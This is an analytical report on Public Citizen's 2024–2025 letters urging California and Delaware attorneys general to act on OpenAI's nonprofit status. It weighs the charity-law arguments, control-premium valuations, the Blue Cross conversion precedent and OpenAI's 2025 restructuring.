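# Public Citizen's 2025 appeal to California's attorney general over OpenAI's for-profit conversion

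## OpenAI's nonprofit and the attorney general's power over it

Public Citizen is an American consumer advocacy group. Between January 2024 and September 2025, Robert Weissman, its president and later co-president, wrote six letters asking California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to act on the charitable status of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The last two also went to Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. Weissman's main argument, as he put it in Marketplace's *With OpenAI seeking profits, activist seeks payback to the public* (2025), was that whoever takes assets out of the nonprofit sector has to pay back their value. The September 2025 letter asked both officials to reject OpenAI's planned restructuring and dissolve its nonprofit, or at least to send the payment owed to charity to an independent body. A month later, they let a restructuring go ahead on conditions, after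 what Jennings described in Delaware News (2025) as "a long and intensive negotiation."

### The charity and the business under it

OpenAI began as a nonprofit corporation, OpenAI, Inc. (OpenAI Nonprofit, which has called itself the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025). Its incorporator signed the Delaware certificate of incorporation on 8 December 2015. OpenAI attached a copy to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's registry of charities. According to that copy, the corporation's specific purpose was to fund the "research, development and distribution of technology" related to AI, for the public's benefit and not for anyone's private gain. The fifth article irrevocably dedicates the corporation's property to that purpose. If the corporation dissolves, whatever remains after its debts are paid must go to another tax-exempt charity or to a government for public use.

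OpenAI's purpose has had more than one wording. In *Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI's Nonprofit Status*, the first of the six, Weissman quoted a goal of advancing digital intelligence "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". That phrase comes from OpenAI's answer to a question about its primary activity on the registration form, not from the certificate, where a court would presumably start. OpenAI also amended the certificate in April 2020, as Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter from law professors, former OpenAI employees and others. The purpose is now to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

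Donors gave OpenAI Nonprofit $130.5 million, according to Hedley and colleagues. The board decided that donations could never pay for the computing power it wanted, so in March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit affiliate, OpenAI LP. That affiliate and its later subsidiaries and successors make up OpenAI For-Profit. The company's lawyers described the growth in computing needs in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta answering a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations. They wrote that GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier.

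OpenAI Nonprofit controlled this business through a manager entity it wholly owned, OpenAI GP LLC. As the general partner of OpenAI LP, OpenAI GP LLC had the power to run the partnership. Investors and employees were limited partners, with a claim on profits but no such power. OpenAI GP LLC also managed another subsidiary, in which Microsoft became a minority owner. The charity's board therefore governed all of these companies, however little of the equity the charity held. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, three specialists in tax and nonprofit law, traced this structure in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024) but could not determine how large the manager entity's ownership share was.

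Under the capped-profit structure, as OpenAI (2019) announced it, first-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. OpenAI expected lower caps in later rounds. Any returns above the caps belonged to OpenAI Nonprofit. A cap as high as the first-round one matters only if the company succeeds on a scale that very few companies reach, though OpenAI said it expected that level of success. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership, and those directors could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

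OpenAI Nonprofit also moved certain assets into the new business in 2019. OpenAI says the nonprofit received in exchange a capped stake equal to the assets' fair market value, as determined by an independent valuation, in addition to its claim on the excess. The company's lawyers described the charity's assets as "principally" these two equity stakes and did not list its power to run the business. Much of the later argument is about whether that power is itself a charitable asset, and what a buyer ought to pay for it.

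The board used the power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a director, stating that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The exact grounds stayed unclear. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and all of OpenAI's employees, and almost all the employees threatened to quit. The dismissal had put a planned sale of their shares at risk. Within four days, by Weissman's account, the board had reversed itself. Altman returned as chief executive, and Helen Toner and other directors who had reportedly voted to remove him left. Adam D'Angelo, a director since at least 2019, stayed. Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024. Public Citizen took this as a sign that the business now controlled the charity. OpenAI maintains that the staff's support for Altman was sincere and that Microsoft has never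 had control.

### Who enforces a charity's purpose

OpenAI Nonprofit has no shareholders, and under the bylaws it filed in California its directors were also its only members, so nobody else could vote them out for straying from the charity's purpose. Supervising them falls mainly to the state's attorney general, who has "primary responsibility" under California's *Government Code section 12598* for protecting the assets of charitable trusts and public benefit corporations. The same section also lets the attorney general recover the cost of lawyers, auditors and experts from the defendants in an enforcement case.

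The attorney general protects property that charities hold in trust. The leading authority for this is *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles* (1953), a California Supreme Court case about property taxes. The charity ran a home for about 350 elderly people and wanted a tax refund. To qualify, it had to show that it had "irrevocably dedicated" its property to charitable purposes. The local authorities objected that the home could amend its articles of incorporation at any time to add non-charitable purposes. The court ruled unanimously for the home. It held that a corporation organized solely for charity receives its assets subject to a charitable trust, as if each donor had written one into the gift. The corporation may amend its articles, but the new purposes apply only to property it acquires afterwards. If it diverted the older property, the attorney general would have a duty to go to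 court.

Nobody in that case had tried to divert anything, so the judges did not have to decide what counts as a diversion. The California Supreme Court came closer to what Public Citizen wants in another 1953 case, concerning the Los Angeles County Pioneer Society. A trial judge had found that the society held its property for charitable purposes and had repudiated the trust. The judge put the Historical Society of Southern California in charge of all the property, and the Supreme Court affirmed. OpenAI's lawyers reply that this and similar cases were about assets going to a charity's own members, whereas OpenAI Nonprofit gave up its assets in 2019 for fair value.

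California officials have left little doubt that they apply the trust rule to OpenAI. According to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company*, Deputy Attorney General Christopher Lamerdin wrote to the company in December 2024 that its assets "are irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose" and asked what they were worth and how it planned to transfer them. OpenAI's lawyers have not conceded that the trust exists, and they argue that even if it does, no one has diverted the charity's stakes in the business to private use.

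Dissolution is a much more severe remedy, and the statutes make it hard to obtain. California's *Corporations Code section 6510* lets the attorney general ask a court to dissolve a nonprofit on several grounds, two of which Weissman cited. One is "persistent and pervasive fraud, mismanagement or abuse of authority" by those in control, or the misuse or waste of the corporation's property. The other is that the corporation "is failing and has continuously failed to carry out its purposes", so that liquidation is reasonably necessary. The events of one week in November 2023 would be unlikely to meet that second test, because Weissman would need to show a lasting pattern. *Corporations Code section 6511* covers serious offenses against the laws on charities. If the corporation can correct the fault, the attorney general must first give it 30 days' written notice and may sue only if it fails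 to act. The court can also order something short of dissolution, which suits a case where the remedy might be a payment or a new board.

It is less clear whether these sections apply to OpenAI Nonprofit, because it is chartered in Delaware and neither section addresses companies from other states. The coalition that petitioned Bonta in April 2025 argued that California law should govern anyway. OpenAI's lawyers chose not to contest the question while they were cooperating with both attorneys general, so it remains unsettled. California's attorney general can, however, suspend or revoke OpenAI's registration as a charity for violations of the state's charity-supervision law. The office can also investigate whether a charity is carrying out the purposes in its articles, under section 12588 of the Government Code. Weissman cited that section in his fifth letter, Public Citizen's *OpenAI's For-Profit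 Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*.

Delaware's power to dissolve the nonprofit looks stronger, since the state issued its charter. The same letter relied on section 284 of Delaware's corporation law, which allows the attorney general to seek the forfeiture of a charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers. Delaware's courts also hold charity directors to a stricter standard than business directors. Hedley and colleagues rely on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 state supreme court decision under which those who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets.

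The choice of state could also affect where the money goes. OpenAI's 2015 certificate would let the assets of a dissolved OpenAI Nonprofit pass to practically any tax-exempt charity. In guidance that Weissman quoted, California's attorney general expects the recipient to have "the same or similar purposes". Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz read Delaware's case law as treating a charity's general assets as devoted to that charity's own purposes. Under either of these stricter rules, it is doubtful that a fund for hospitals could receive the assets of a charity whose purpose concerns AGI.

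### The Blue Cross precedent

Weissman's model for OpenAI is the 1990s conversion of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer. Blue Cross created a for-profit company, WellPoint Health Networks, and moved most of its insurance business into it. State regulators approved the deal in 1993 without requiring any payment to charity. In 1994 the Department of Corporations, which oversaw health insurers, concluded that the deal had failed to protect the charity's assets, and reopened it. According to Consumer Reports' *Some Examples of Decisions by Courts and Regulators* (2013), Blue Cross offered $100 million and the department's commissioner, Gary Mendoza, turned it down.

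By September 1994 Blue Cross was proposing a foundation with more than $2 billion. *Blue Cross Foundation Proposal Wins Support* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reported that most speakers at a public meeting that December backed the plan, but some critics wanted safeguards to stop the foundation from funneling money back to WellPoint. Mendoza refused to be rushed, and the department hired independent consultants to value the company and advise on how the new charities should run. In the end Blue Cross gave all its assets, worth more than $3.2 billion, to two new grant-making bodies, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. This was about 32 times its first offer, and the foundations received it as a mixture of cash and shares in the for-profit company.

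Other states did worse. The record that Consumer Reports compiled is patchier than Weissman's account to Marketplace, which was that wherever Blue Cross plans converted, the for-profit company had to pay back the full value of what it was privatizing. Georgia's regulators approved a conversion without looking at charitable obligations, and nine consumer organizations had to sue to recover between $70 million and $80 million. Kentucky recovered $45 million six years after a merger that its insurance department had readily approved. In Kansas, a court held that the insurer had been accumulating charitable assets only until 1969, and the parties settled for $75 million. These cases support the principle that a converting charity owes something, but how much it pays has depended heavily on how hard officials pressed for payment and whether anyone outside government pressured them to do so.

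Much of the California case applies to OpenAI. As with OpenAI, a charity had put its main business into a for-profit subsidiary, and officials had to work out afterwards what the charitable sector was owed. Mendoza's example shows that a regulator can reopen a deal the state has already approved, and that a company's opening figure may be a small fraction of what it finally pays.

The health conversions had a different legal basis, though. State law specifically required nonprofit health insurers to give charity the value of any assets they converted, and the industry's own regulator enforced it. OpenAI's lawyers point out in their letter to Bonta that those conversions relied on statutes written for health care, and that no such statute covers AI companies. Bonta would have to rely on general charity law, which may well be enough, given *Pacific Home*, but contains no formula for the price.

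The recipient would also be different. Under the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, OpenAI Nonprofit would survive, give up control of the business and be paid in shares. The Blue Cross foundations also took part of their payment in shares, but they were new, and regulators helped design their governance. OpenAI proposed to pay the existing charity, whose board already governed the business. Weissman told Marketplace that the company would be making the payment "basically by paying themselves".

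Hedley and colleagues have a more basic objection to treating the matter as a sale. Money from an insurer can buy health care, so the Blue Cross foundations could pursue something close to the old charity's purpose. OpenAI Nonprofit exists to see that AGI turns out well for humanity, and they argue that no sum would let it do that as effectively as control of a leading AI company. They compare the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. In May 2025 OpenAI changed its plan and promised that the nonprofit would keep control. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI's lawyers then argued that the Blue Cross comparison "misses the mark" because the nonprofit was not converting.

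## The letters of 2024: dissolve the nonprofit or make the business pay

### The case that the business had taken over

Weissman sent the first letter on 9 January 2024, seven weeks after Altman's return. He asked Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI For-Profit now controlled OpenAI Nonprofit, and to seek to dissolve the nonprofit if it did. His main evidence was how the November fight had ended. Helen Toner said after leaving the board that Altman's dismissal had been about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". It seemed to Weissman that the directors had lost their seats for doing their job, which suggested that the nonprofit was now "the subordinate partner". He acknowledged that outsiders could not see clearly how OpenAI now worked and did not claim to have proved his case.

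A charity may own a business. In *Questioning OpenAI's Nonprofit Status* (2024), Weissman told Hendrix that a museum can run a profit-seeking gift shop, as long as the shop's purpose doesn't overwhelm the museum's. OpenAI was unusual because its business was so large compared with its nonprofit. The nonprofit reported assets of about $18.5 million, while a planned sale of employees' shares valued the business at $86 billion. Weissman guessed that the nonprofit owned only a tiny percentage of the business. He said the nonprofit's worth was "not calculable from the outside" but must be billions of dollars, and he wanted the money to endow foundations for AI ethics and safety.

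The next two letters gave Weissman evidence of a lasting pattern beyond the events of November. On 5 March Public Citizen (2024) wrote about the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million venture fund. Axios, a news site, had reported that Altman was the fund's sole owner. OpenAI managed the fund but, unlike Microsoft, had no money in it. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary, but it had lasted more than a year. Altman gave up ownership later that month. Weissman argued that a nonprofit in control of its own network would not have let its chief executive own part of it. He expressly did not claim that Altman had profited.

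The fund had also reportedly invested $5 million in Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, and OpenAI had agreed to develop AI models for its robots. Weissman saw no sign that the nonprofit had checked the deal against its mission. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI set up the business in 2019 to make commercial deals, and outsiders would not normally see a board deliberate over one.

Weissman also drew on a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI cofounder and early donor, had filed days before. Musk alleged that OpenAI was keeping the design of its GPT-4 model secret for commercial reasons, and that the new directors knew more about business than about AI ethics. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached it. Musk argued that a board friendly to Microsoft would have "every reason to delay" that finding. Musk was suing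 OpenAI and competing with it, so his account of the directors calls for some caution, but the incentive he described follows from the terms of the license.

*June 2024 Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General* (Weissman, 2024) had better evidence, because it came from people who had worked inside OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its research on long-term safety, had resigned in May. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had promised their team 20 percent of its computing power. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team. Leike was a party to a dispute about priorities, but his complaint was about how OpenAI had used its resources over many months, which is much closer to the test in the statute.

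By then Toner had also given a fuller account. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned the Startup Fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about safety processes. If she was right, management was escaping the board's supervision a year before the dismissal, which is different from the directors abandoning the mission. Weissman later cited the same board as the model of a true nonprofit board.

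In the rest of the June letter, Weissman objected to Voice Mode, a planned feature that would let ChatGPT speak in convincingly human voices, arguing that it could help fraudsters and make users emotionally dependent. He noted that Google had decided against such voices for its own assistant, but conceded that this did not by itself prove anything about OpenAI's nonprofit status. He also raised Altman's outside investments, which the Wall Street Journal valued at $2.8 billion or more. OpenAI was in talks to buy electricity from Helion, a nuclear fusion company that Altman chaired and had put $375 million into. Reddit's shares rose 10 percent after it announced a partnership with OpenAI, adding $69 million to the value of Altman's stake. Altman had reportedly stayed out of the Helion talks, and OpenAI said its independent directors had approved the Reddit deal. Weissman asked for an investigation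 into possible private inurement, an insider's improper gain from a charity's resources.

### A price of at least $30 billion

On 25 September 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to remove the business from nonprofit control. This made Weissman's task easier, because if OpenAI converted voluntarily, he would not have to prove that the nonprofit had failed, only that someone owed charity compensation for what the nonprofit was giving up. The fourth letter, dated 30 September, included an estimate of the amount.

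The calculation uses a control premium, the extra amount a buyer pays, beyond the price of a company's shares, for the power to run it. Public Citizen (2024) put the normal premium at 20 to 30 percent of a company's value. OpenAI was closing a funding round that reportedly valued the business at $150 billion, so the premium would be $30 billion to $45 billion. Weissman treated the lower figure as a minimum.

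Weissman gave two reasons the nonprofit should be paid more. First, an ordinary buyer of control has different ideas about how to make money, but OpenAI's new controllers could turn a company meant to benefit humanity into one meant to maximize profit, so control should be worth more to them. Second, the nonprofit would lose its right to all returns above investors' profit caps, and he wanted separate compensation for that. All of this would be in addition to any shares the nonprofit owned.

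The 20 to 30 percent range is a reasonable average. *Value of Corporate Control* (Hanouna, Sarin and Shapiro, 2013) used 29,391 acquisitions of stakes in public companies between 1986 and 2011 to compare buyers who gained a majority with similar buyers who took only a minority stake. In the United States, the median premium over the share price was 20 to 30 percentage points higher for the majority buyers.

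Whether the average fits OpenAI is much less clear. Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, argues in *The Value of Control* that there can be no rule of thumb, and that the notion that control is always worth 20 to 30 percent "cannot be right". He instead estimates what a company would be worth under the buyer and subtracts what it is worth as currently run. In July 2005, for instance, shares in the video rental chain Blockbuster traded at $9.50. Damodaran estimated that better management would make them worth $12.47, so a buyer could justify paying up to $2.97 extra per share, or 31 percent. Control of an already well-run company is worth far less. This reasoning supports Weissman's view that a change of purpose could be worth more than a change of managers. But applying it to OpenAI requires two valuations, one with nonprofit control and one without, and the public had only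 one.

The estimate also depends on whether the $150 billion that Weissman started from already included some of the premium. The funding round ultimately valued OpenAI at $157 billion and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, was conditional on OpenAI leaving the nonprofit's control. In the takeovers that Hanouna and colleagues studied, the premium comes on top of the market price. If OpenAI's investors had already priced in the change of control, the $150 billion included part of the premium, and the same percentages would give $25 billion to about $35 billion. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about the percentages themselves.

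Another problem is that Weissman applied the premium to the whole company. In an ordinary takeover, shareholders receive a premium on the shares they sell, and nobody outside OpenAI knew how many the nonprofit had. He argued that the nonprofit should be paid for all of the power to run the business because it alone held that power. Lawyers disagreed about this. In Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, Karen Blackistone, an investment firm's general counsel, saw no legal duty to pay for control separately, while Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz thought the nonprofit had to be compensated for everything of value it lost. The valuation experts could not tell whether it was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. Chan Loui inferred from a tax filing that the nonprofit was probably entitled to no more than half of future profits, which would cap the value of that share at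 $78.5 billion.

The investors' terms help reconcile Weissman's two main claims, which may seem to conflict: that the nonprofit had already lost control, and that it should be paid $30 billion for that control. Transformer reported that OpenAI would have to repay the $6.6 billion it had just raised, with 9 percent interest, if it did not change its structure within two years. Investors would probably not have insisted on that if they thought the nonprofit's legal power meant nothing.

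Weissman's $30 billion does not look excessive beside what OpenAI was reportedly willing to pay. According to Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*, the company planned in October 2024 to give the nonprofit at least a quarter of the new business, a stake then worth $37.5 billion. By late January 2025 the reported amount was around $30 billion. Those sums would have settled the nonprofit's entire claim, however, whereas Weissman wanted $30 billion for control alone. Chan Loui discussed another approach on the 80,000 Hours podcast, which is to ask what rival bidders would pay. Musk offered $97.4 billion in February 2025. He had reasons to disrupt OpenAI's plans, so his bid is poor evidence of what a neutral buyer would have paid, but it made $30 billion harder to defend as full payment.

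### Terms for AGI

Weissman wrote that "money is not enough" in *To Convert to For-Profit Status, OpenAI Should Pay $30+ Billion, Share Technology* (2024), the day after the September letter. He also wanted the public to have rights to any AGI that OpenAI developed, which went well beyond anything in the Blue Cross case.

Under Weissman's proposal, OpenAI would pay for an independent board of experts that reported to California's attorney general. The experts would first define AGI. Twice a year, OpenAI would tell them how its technology was developing, with some protection for trade secrets. They would publish short reports on how close the company was to AGI and give the attorney general longer ones. If they found that OpenAI had reached AGI, Weissman saw "a strong argument" for transferring the technology outright to the State of California, which would license it for humanity's benefit.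 At the very least, OpenAI would have to license it free of charge to California and the federal government, which could both relicense it to users who guaranteed to use it safely.

Weissman based this on OpenAI's charter, a 2018 statement of principles in which the company promised to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid concentrating power unduly. He argued that a for-profit company with a monopoly on AGI would break that promise. If Microsoft's license had adopted the expert board's findings, the board would also have dealt with the problem Musk had raised about the license, because OpenAI's directors would no longer have decided when AGI had arrived.

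Weissman called the plan "both unorthodox and complicated", and acknowledged that AGI had no agreed definition and no regulator. Giving such a technology to one state government would also concentrate power, and an office that supervises charities is poorly suited to managing it. The milder option would spread the technology among more users, but each new licensee could misuse it or have it stolen. The reporting requirement is easier to defend because it would transfer no property, and an attorney general could plausibly make it a condition of approving a conversion. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in October 2025 to have an independent panel verify AGI, according to Fortune (2025), but as part of a commercial deal that gave Microsoft access to the technology through 2032.

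### Who should receive the money

Since January, Weissman had assumed that any payment would go to new foundations. But in October Bret Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's board, told Fortune (2024) that the nonprofit would continue to exist and would receive "full value for its current stake" in the business. In December Weissman responded to reports of this plan with his fifth letter, addressed to Jennings as well as Bonta. Jennings had opened a review on 9 October, according to Delaware News.

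Weissman argued that a sale between strangers usually produces a fair price because the seller wants more and the buyer wants to pay less, but at OpenAI the seller's directors also governed the buyer. The conflict was clearest for Altman, who had rejoined the nonprofit's board in March 2024 and would run the independent business. Bloomberg had reported that he might receive 7 percent of it, worth roughly $10 billion. Altman reportedly denied the figure, but Taylor confirmed that directors had discussed whether giving him shares would be "beneficial to the company and our mission". Public Citizen objected to that phrase. In Weissman's view, the directors owed their duty to the mission alone and should not have considered what was good for the company once the two organizations were separating.

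He did not think the usual safeguards would work, because the remaining directors would still be close to Altman if he recused himself, and an outside adjudicator would be working for the same conflicted organizations. Chan Loui similarly told Transformer that the board was friendly to Altman and lacked the people who had tried to protect the nonprofit's purpose.

Weissman also argued that the nonprofit had conceded the outcome before negotiations began. The new investors had reportedly secured a promise that nonprofit control would end within two years, and he reasoned that the nonprofit must have agreed because it still had control. Computing's *OpenAI’s record funding round comes with strings attached* likewise reported that investors could withdraw their money if the conversion failed. Weissman's inference relies on press reports but is reasonable. Even so, a determined seller could have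 used the deadline as leverage, because the business needed the nonprofit's consent in time and had billions of dollars at stake. The promise was damaging mainly because the directors didn't want the business to miss the deadline, so Weissman's argument depends on the conflict of interest and adds less to it than he suggested.

Payment in shares would create more conflicts. OpenAI was short of cash, and $30 billion in shares would be 20 percent of a $150 billion company, probably enough to make the nonprofit its largest shareholder. Weissman expected investors to resist that by limiting the nonprofit's votes or its freedom to sell. He did not trust the existing board to negotiate those limits on the nonprofit's behalf.

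A new charity would still face part of this problem, because it would presumably hold the same shares, and its wealth would depend on the success of the company whose conduct it was meant to counterbalance. But its directors could at least negotiate the terms and decide when to sell without also being responsible for the business. Weissman did not say who should appoint them.

### OpenAI's plan and Weissman's reply

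OpenAI (2024) set out its plan on 27 December. The business would become a Delaware public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in it, at a value set by independent financial advisers. The nonprofit would also hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said the plan would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history.

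OpenAI's main reason for restructuring was to raise money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take around $10 billion. By the end of 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI said investors on that scale wanted conventional shares. It also said that under the existing structure the board could not directly consider the interests of those who financed the mission, and the nonprofit could not easily do much besides control the business. Fortune (2024) expected the change to affect the limits on investors' returns and the arrangement that kept investors from profiting from AGI.

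OpenAI did need capital, but that need is a better argument for issuing ordinary shares than for ending nonprofit control. OpenAI weakened the case for ending that control when it reversed course in May 2025. The board could not weigh investors' interests because OpenAI had designed the structure that way. OpenAI told investors in the operating agreement that the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit.

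Weissman replied the same day, in Public Citizen's *OpenAI Restructuring Plan Must Require Payback of Assets’ Value to Independent Charity*. He repeated his demands for a $30 billion minimum and an independent recipient, and insisted that the attorneys general set the price themselves instead of relying on advisers OpenAI had chosen. On AGI, he now asked only that the company share it broadly, and did not mention transferring it to California.

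He told Marketplace on 6 January 2025 that OpenAI had abandoned its original vision well before the conversion, and that "the genie is already out of the bottle", which is why he was willing to let the nonprofit give up control. He thought the money could do more good elsewhere, preferably spread among several foundations. They could pay for safety research, support startups committed to staying nonprofit, help people on low incomes use new technology, and fund campaigns against the market power of companies like OpenAI.

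Later that month OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion joint venture to build data centers and energy infrastructure. Weissman told The Markup that this was further evidence that the nonprofit "doesn't really exist as an independent body". It is weak evidence, since a board that sincerely believed AGI required enormous computing power might have approved the same project. He also asked Bonta, whose office had already questioned OpenAI about its assets, to find out which intellectual property belonged to OpenAI and its subsidiaries, and how that affected the premium the business should pay.

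## The September 2025 letter: reject the new plan

### What OpenAI gave up and what it kept

When Musk made his bid in February 2025, Weissman said in a Public Citizen statement that a genuine offer would set the price the business owed charity for its independence. On 5 May, OpenAI dropped its plan to make the business independent and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It said it had made this decision after talking to civic leaders and both attorneys general. The business would still become a public benefit corporation (PBC), in which the nonprofit would receive shares, and investors' profits would no longer be capped.

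Altman explained the end of the cap in a letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published with the plan. He wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors. He also wanted ordinary stock because OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars, and might eventually need trillions, to make its services available to everyone.

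The first reason is weak. Competition makes profits above the caps less likely, which lowers the value of the nonprofit's claim to them, but that is no reason for the nonprofit to give up the claim. The need for money is a better argument. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors without lifting the caps on earlier ones.

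Weissman dismissed the May plan as "effectively a commitment to maintain the status quo". In his statement for Public Citizen, he said the nonprofit had done nothing discernible to restrain the business and that he saw no reason to expect that to change. He still wanted the business to become independent once it had paid fair value to charity, which he guessed "probably now approaches $100 billion".

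On 11 September, Taylor announced in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025) reported that OpenAI was close to resolving "painful negotiations" with Microsoft, its top shareholder. On 12 September, Weissman wrote to Bonta and Jennings for the first time since December. OpenAI was now offering at least as much as he had suggested in May, and the nonprofit would keep control. He still thought the amount might be too low, but he cared more about who would receive it.

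### What Weissman asked for

In Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Weissman urged the two officials to reject the plan "categorically". He wrote that the best solution was to dissolve the nonprofit and give its shares and its control of the business to new charities that would pursue its original mission. If the officials decided against dissolution, he wrote, they should at least make OpenAI pay one or more independent charities instead of the nonprofit.

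He no longer demanded the $30 billion control premium or the public rights to AGI. Both had been conditions for letting the business leave the nonprofit's control, and under the new plan the nonprofit would keep control.

In May Weissman had wanted the business to become an independent company, but in September he asked for control of it to be transferred to new charities. This brought him closer to Hedley and colleagues, who had argued that no sum of money could replace control. Unlike the Blue Cross foundations, which only had to make grants, these charities would have to supervise one of the world's leading AI companies. Weissman did not say who would choose their directors or how several charities would share control.

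### Four examples of a "rubber stamp"

Weissman argued for dissolution because the nonprofit had become "little more than a rubber stamp" for the business. He added four examples to those in his earlier letters.

The first was OpenAI's lobbying. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that OpenAI considered regulation of AI essential. By March 2025, Weissman wrote, the company wanted "absolute preemption", meaning that federal law would override all state regulation of AI, including California's and Delaware's. The proposal that OpenAI's vice president of global affairs sent to the White House (Lehane, 2025) is narrower in places. It describes a voluntary, "tightly-scoped" partnership in which companies would share information with the federal government in exchange for protection from state rules on the security of the most advanced models, such as those in California's bill SB 1047. But Lehane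 also offered the partnership as relief from all 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year, so Weissman's reading has some basis.

Google wanted federal preemption too, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*. This helps Weissman's argument a little, because it means OpenAI was lobbying like an ordinary technology company, but it doesn't show that the nonprofit's directors had stopped thinking about the mission. Lehane argued that state laws would burden American companies more than Chinese ones, and a director who feared China would reach AGI first could sincerely agree.

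The second example is the weakest. In January 2025 Adebayo Ogunlesi, a senior managing director at the investment firm BlackRock, joined the nonprofit's board. Taylor praised his record of "driving success" and "navigating complex and dynamic commercial landscapes", and Weissman concluded that Ogunlesi was there to serve a for-profit mission. But OpenAI (2025) also said in the announcement that he complemented the board's existing expertise in AI safety and nonprofits. Ogunlesi invests in infrastructure, and that experience is clearly useful to a charity that controls a company building data centers. Weissman would have made a stronger case by looking at the whole board. Of the eight independent directors OpenAI's lawyers listed that May, only Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, was a researcher in AI safety.

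The third example involved a conflict of interest. The press had reported that Altman would co-found Merge Labs, a company developing devices that connect brains to computers, and that OpenAI's venture arm would help fund it. Merge was also reportedly working with Alex Blania, who ran Tools for Humanity, an eye-scanning identity company that Altman had co-founded and chaired. Weissman conceded that the details were "murky", but OpenAI confirmed the main ones in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026). It said that it was investing and would collaborate with Merge on AI models, and that Blania and Altman were among the founders, Altman "in a personal capacity". The funding round came to about $250 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026).

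A business under a charity's control put money into a company that one of the charity's directors had co-founded. That could be proper if directors with no stake in Merge examined the deal and found the terms fair. OpenAI's announcement does not mention such a review. The deal is a good reason to investigate, since an attorney general can demand the board's records, but it is not yet a reason for dissolution.

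Weissman's last example, chatbot safety, was the closest to the nonprofit's purpose. He argued that OpenAI often led the industry in releasing risky products, and repeated his earlier warning about emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots. He mentioned a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide, both of which followed extensive use of ChatGPT. Bonta and Jennings had raised the same deaths with OpenAI a week earlier, and Weissman quoted their view that OpenAI and the industry were "not where they need to be". He acknowledged that this criticism included OpenAI's competitors, but argued that OpenAI's nonprofit had made safety part of its mission, so a failure that might be merely negligent at another company was evidence that the charity was not doing its job. This is a fair point, but an independent board can also make serious mistakes about safety.

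None of the four examples shows directors approving something they believed was bad for the mission. Weissman inferred that OpenAI's behavior "makes complete sense" if it is a for-profit company. It makes nearly as much sense if the directors believe that commercial success is the best way to bring AGI to everyone, which is what OpenAI has said since 2019. The lack of examples of directors restraining management may be stronger evidence. When OpenAI's lawyers defended the board to Bonta in May, they listed five new independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and a new committee on mission and strategy. They mentioned no occasion since Altman's return when the directors had stopped management from doing something. The closest they came was the board's decision to keep control, made after consulting the two attorneys general.

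### Accountable to almost no one

Weissman also thought the new plan might be worse than the old arrangement. The nonprofit would appoint the directors of the business and would probably be its largest shareholder too, which he called a "double level of unaccountability". In an ordinary company, shareholders who dislike what management is doing can vote against the directors. At OpenAI, if the business really controlled the nonprofit, the business's managers would be answering to themselves. In Public Citizen's *OpenAI’s Nonprofit Should Not Be Allowed to Receive $100B Stake*, he compared the plan to a dual-class structure, in which one group of shares carries much more voting power than the rest.

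Weissman's point was that OpenAI's managers would escape discipline from both a charity and investors. This may seem to contradict the rest of the letter, since ordinary shareholders would presumably push OpenAI toward profit. But the argument works only if the nonprofit is captured. If it is independent, its power to ignore other shareholders protects the mission, and Weissman's own preferred remedy would give new charities the same combination of control and shares.

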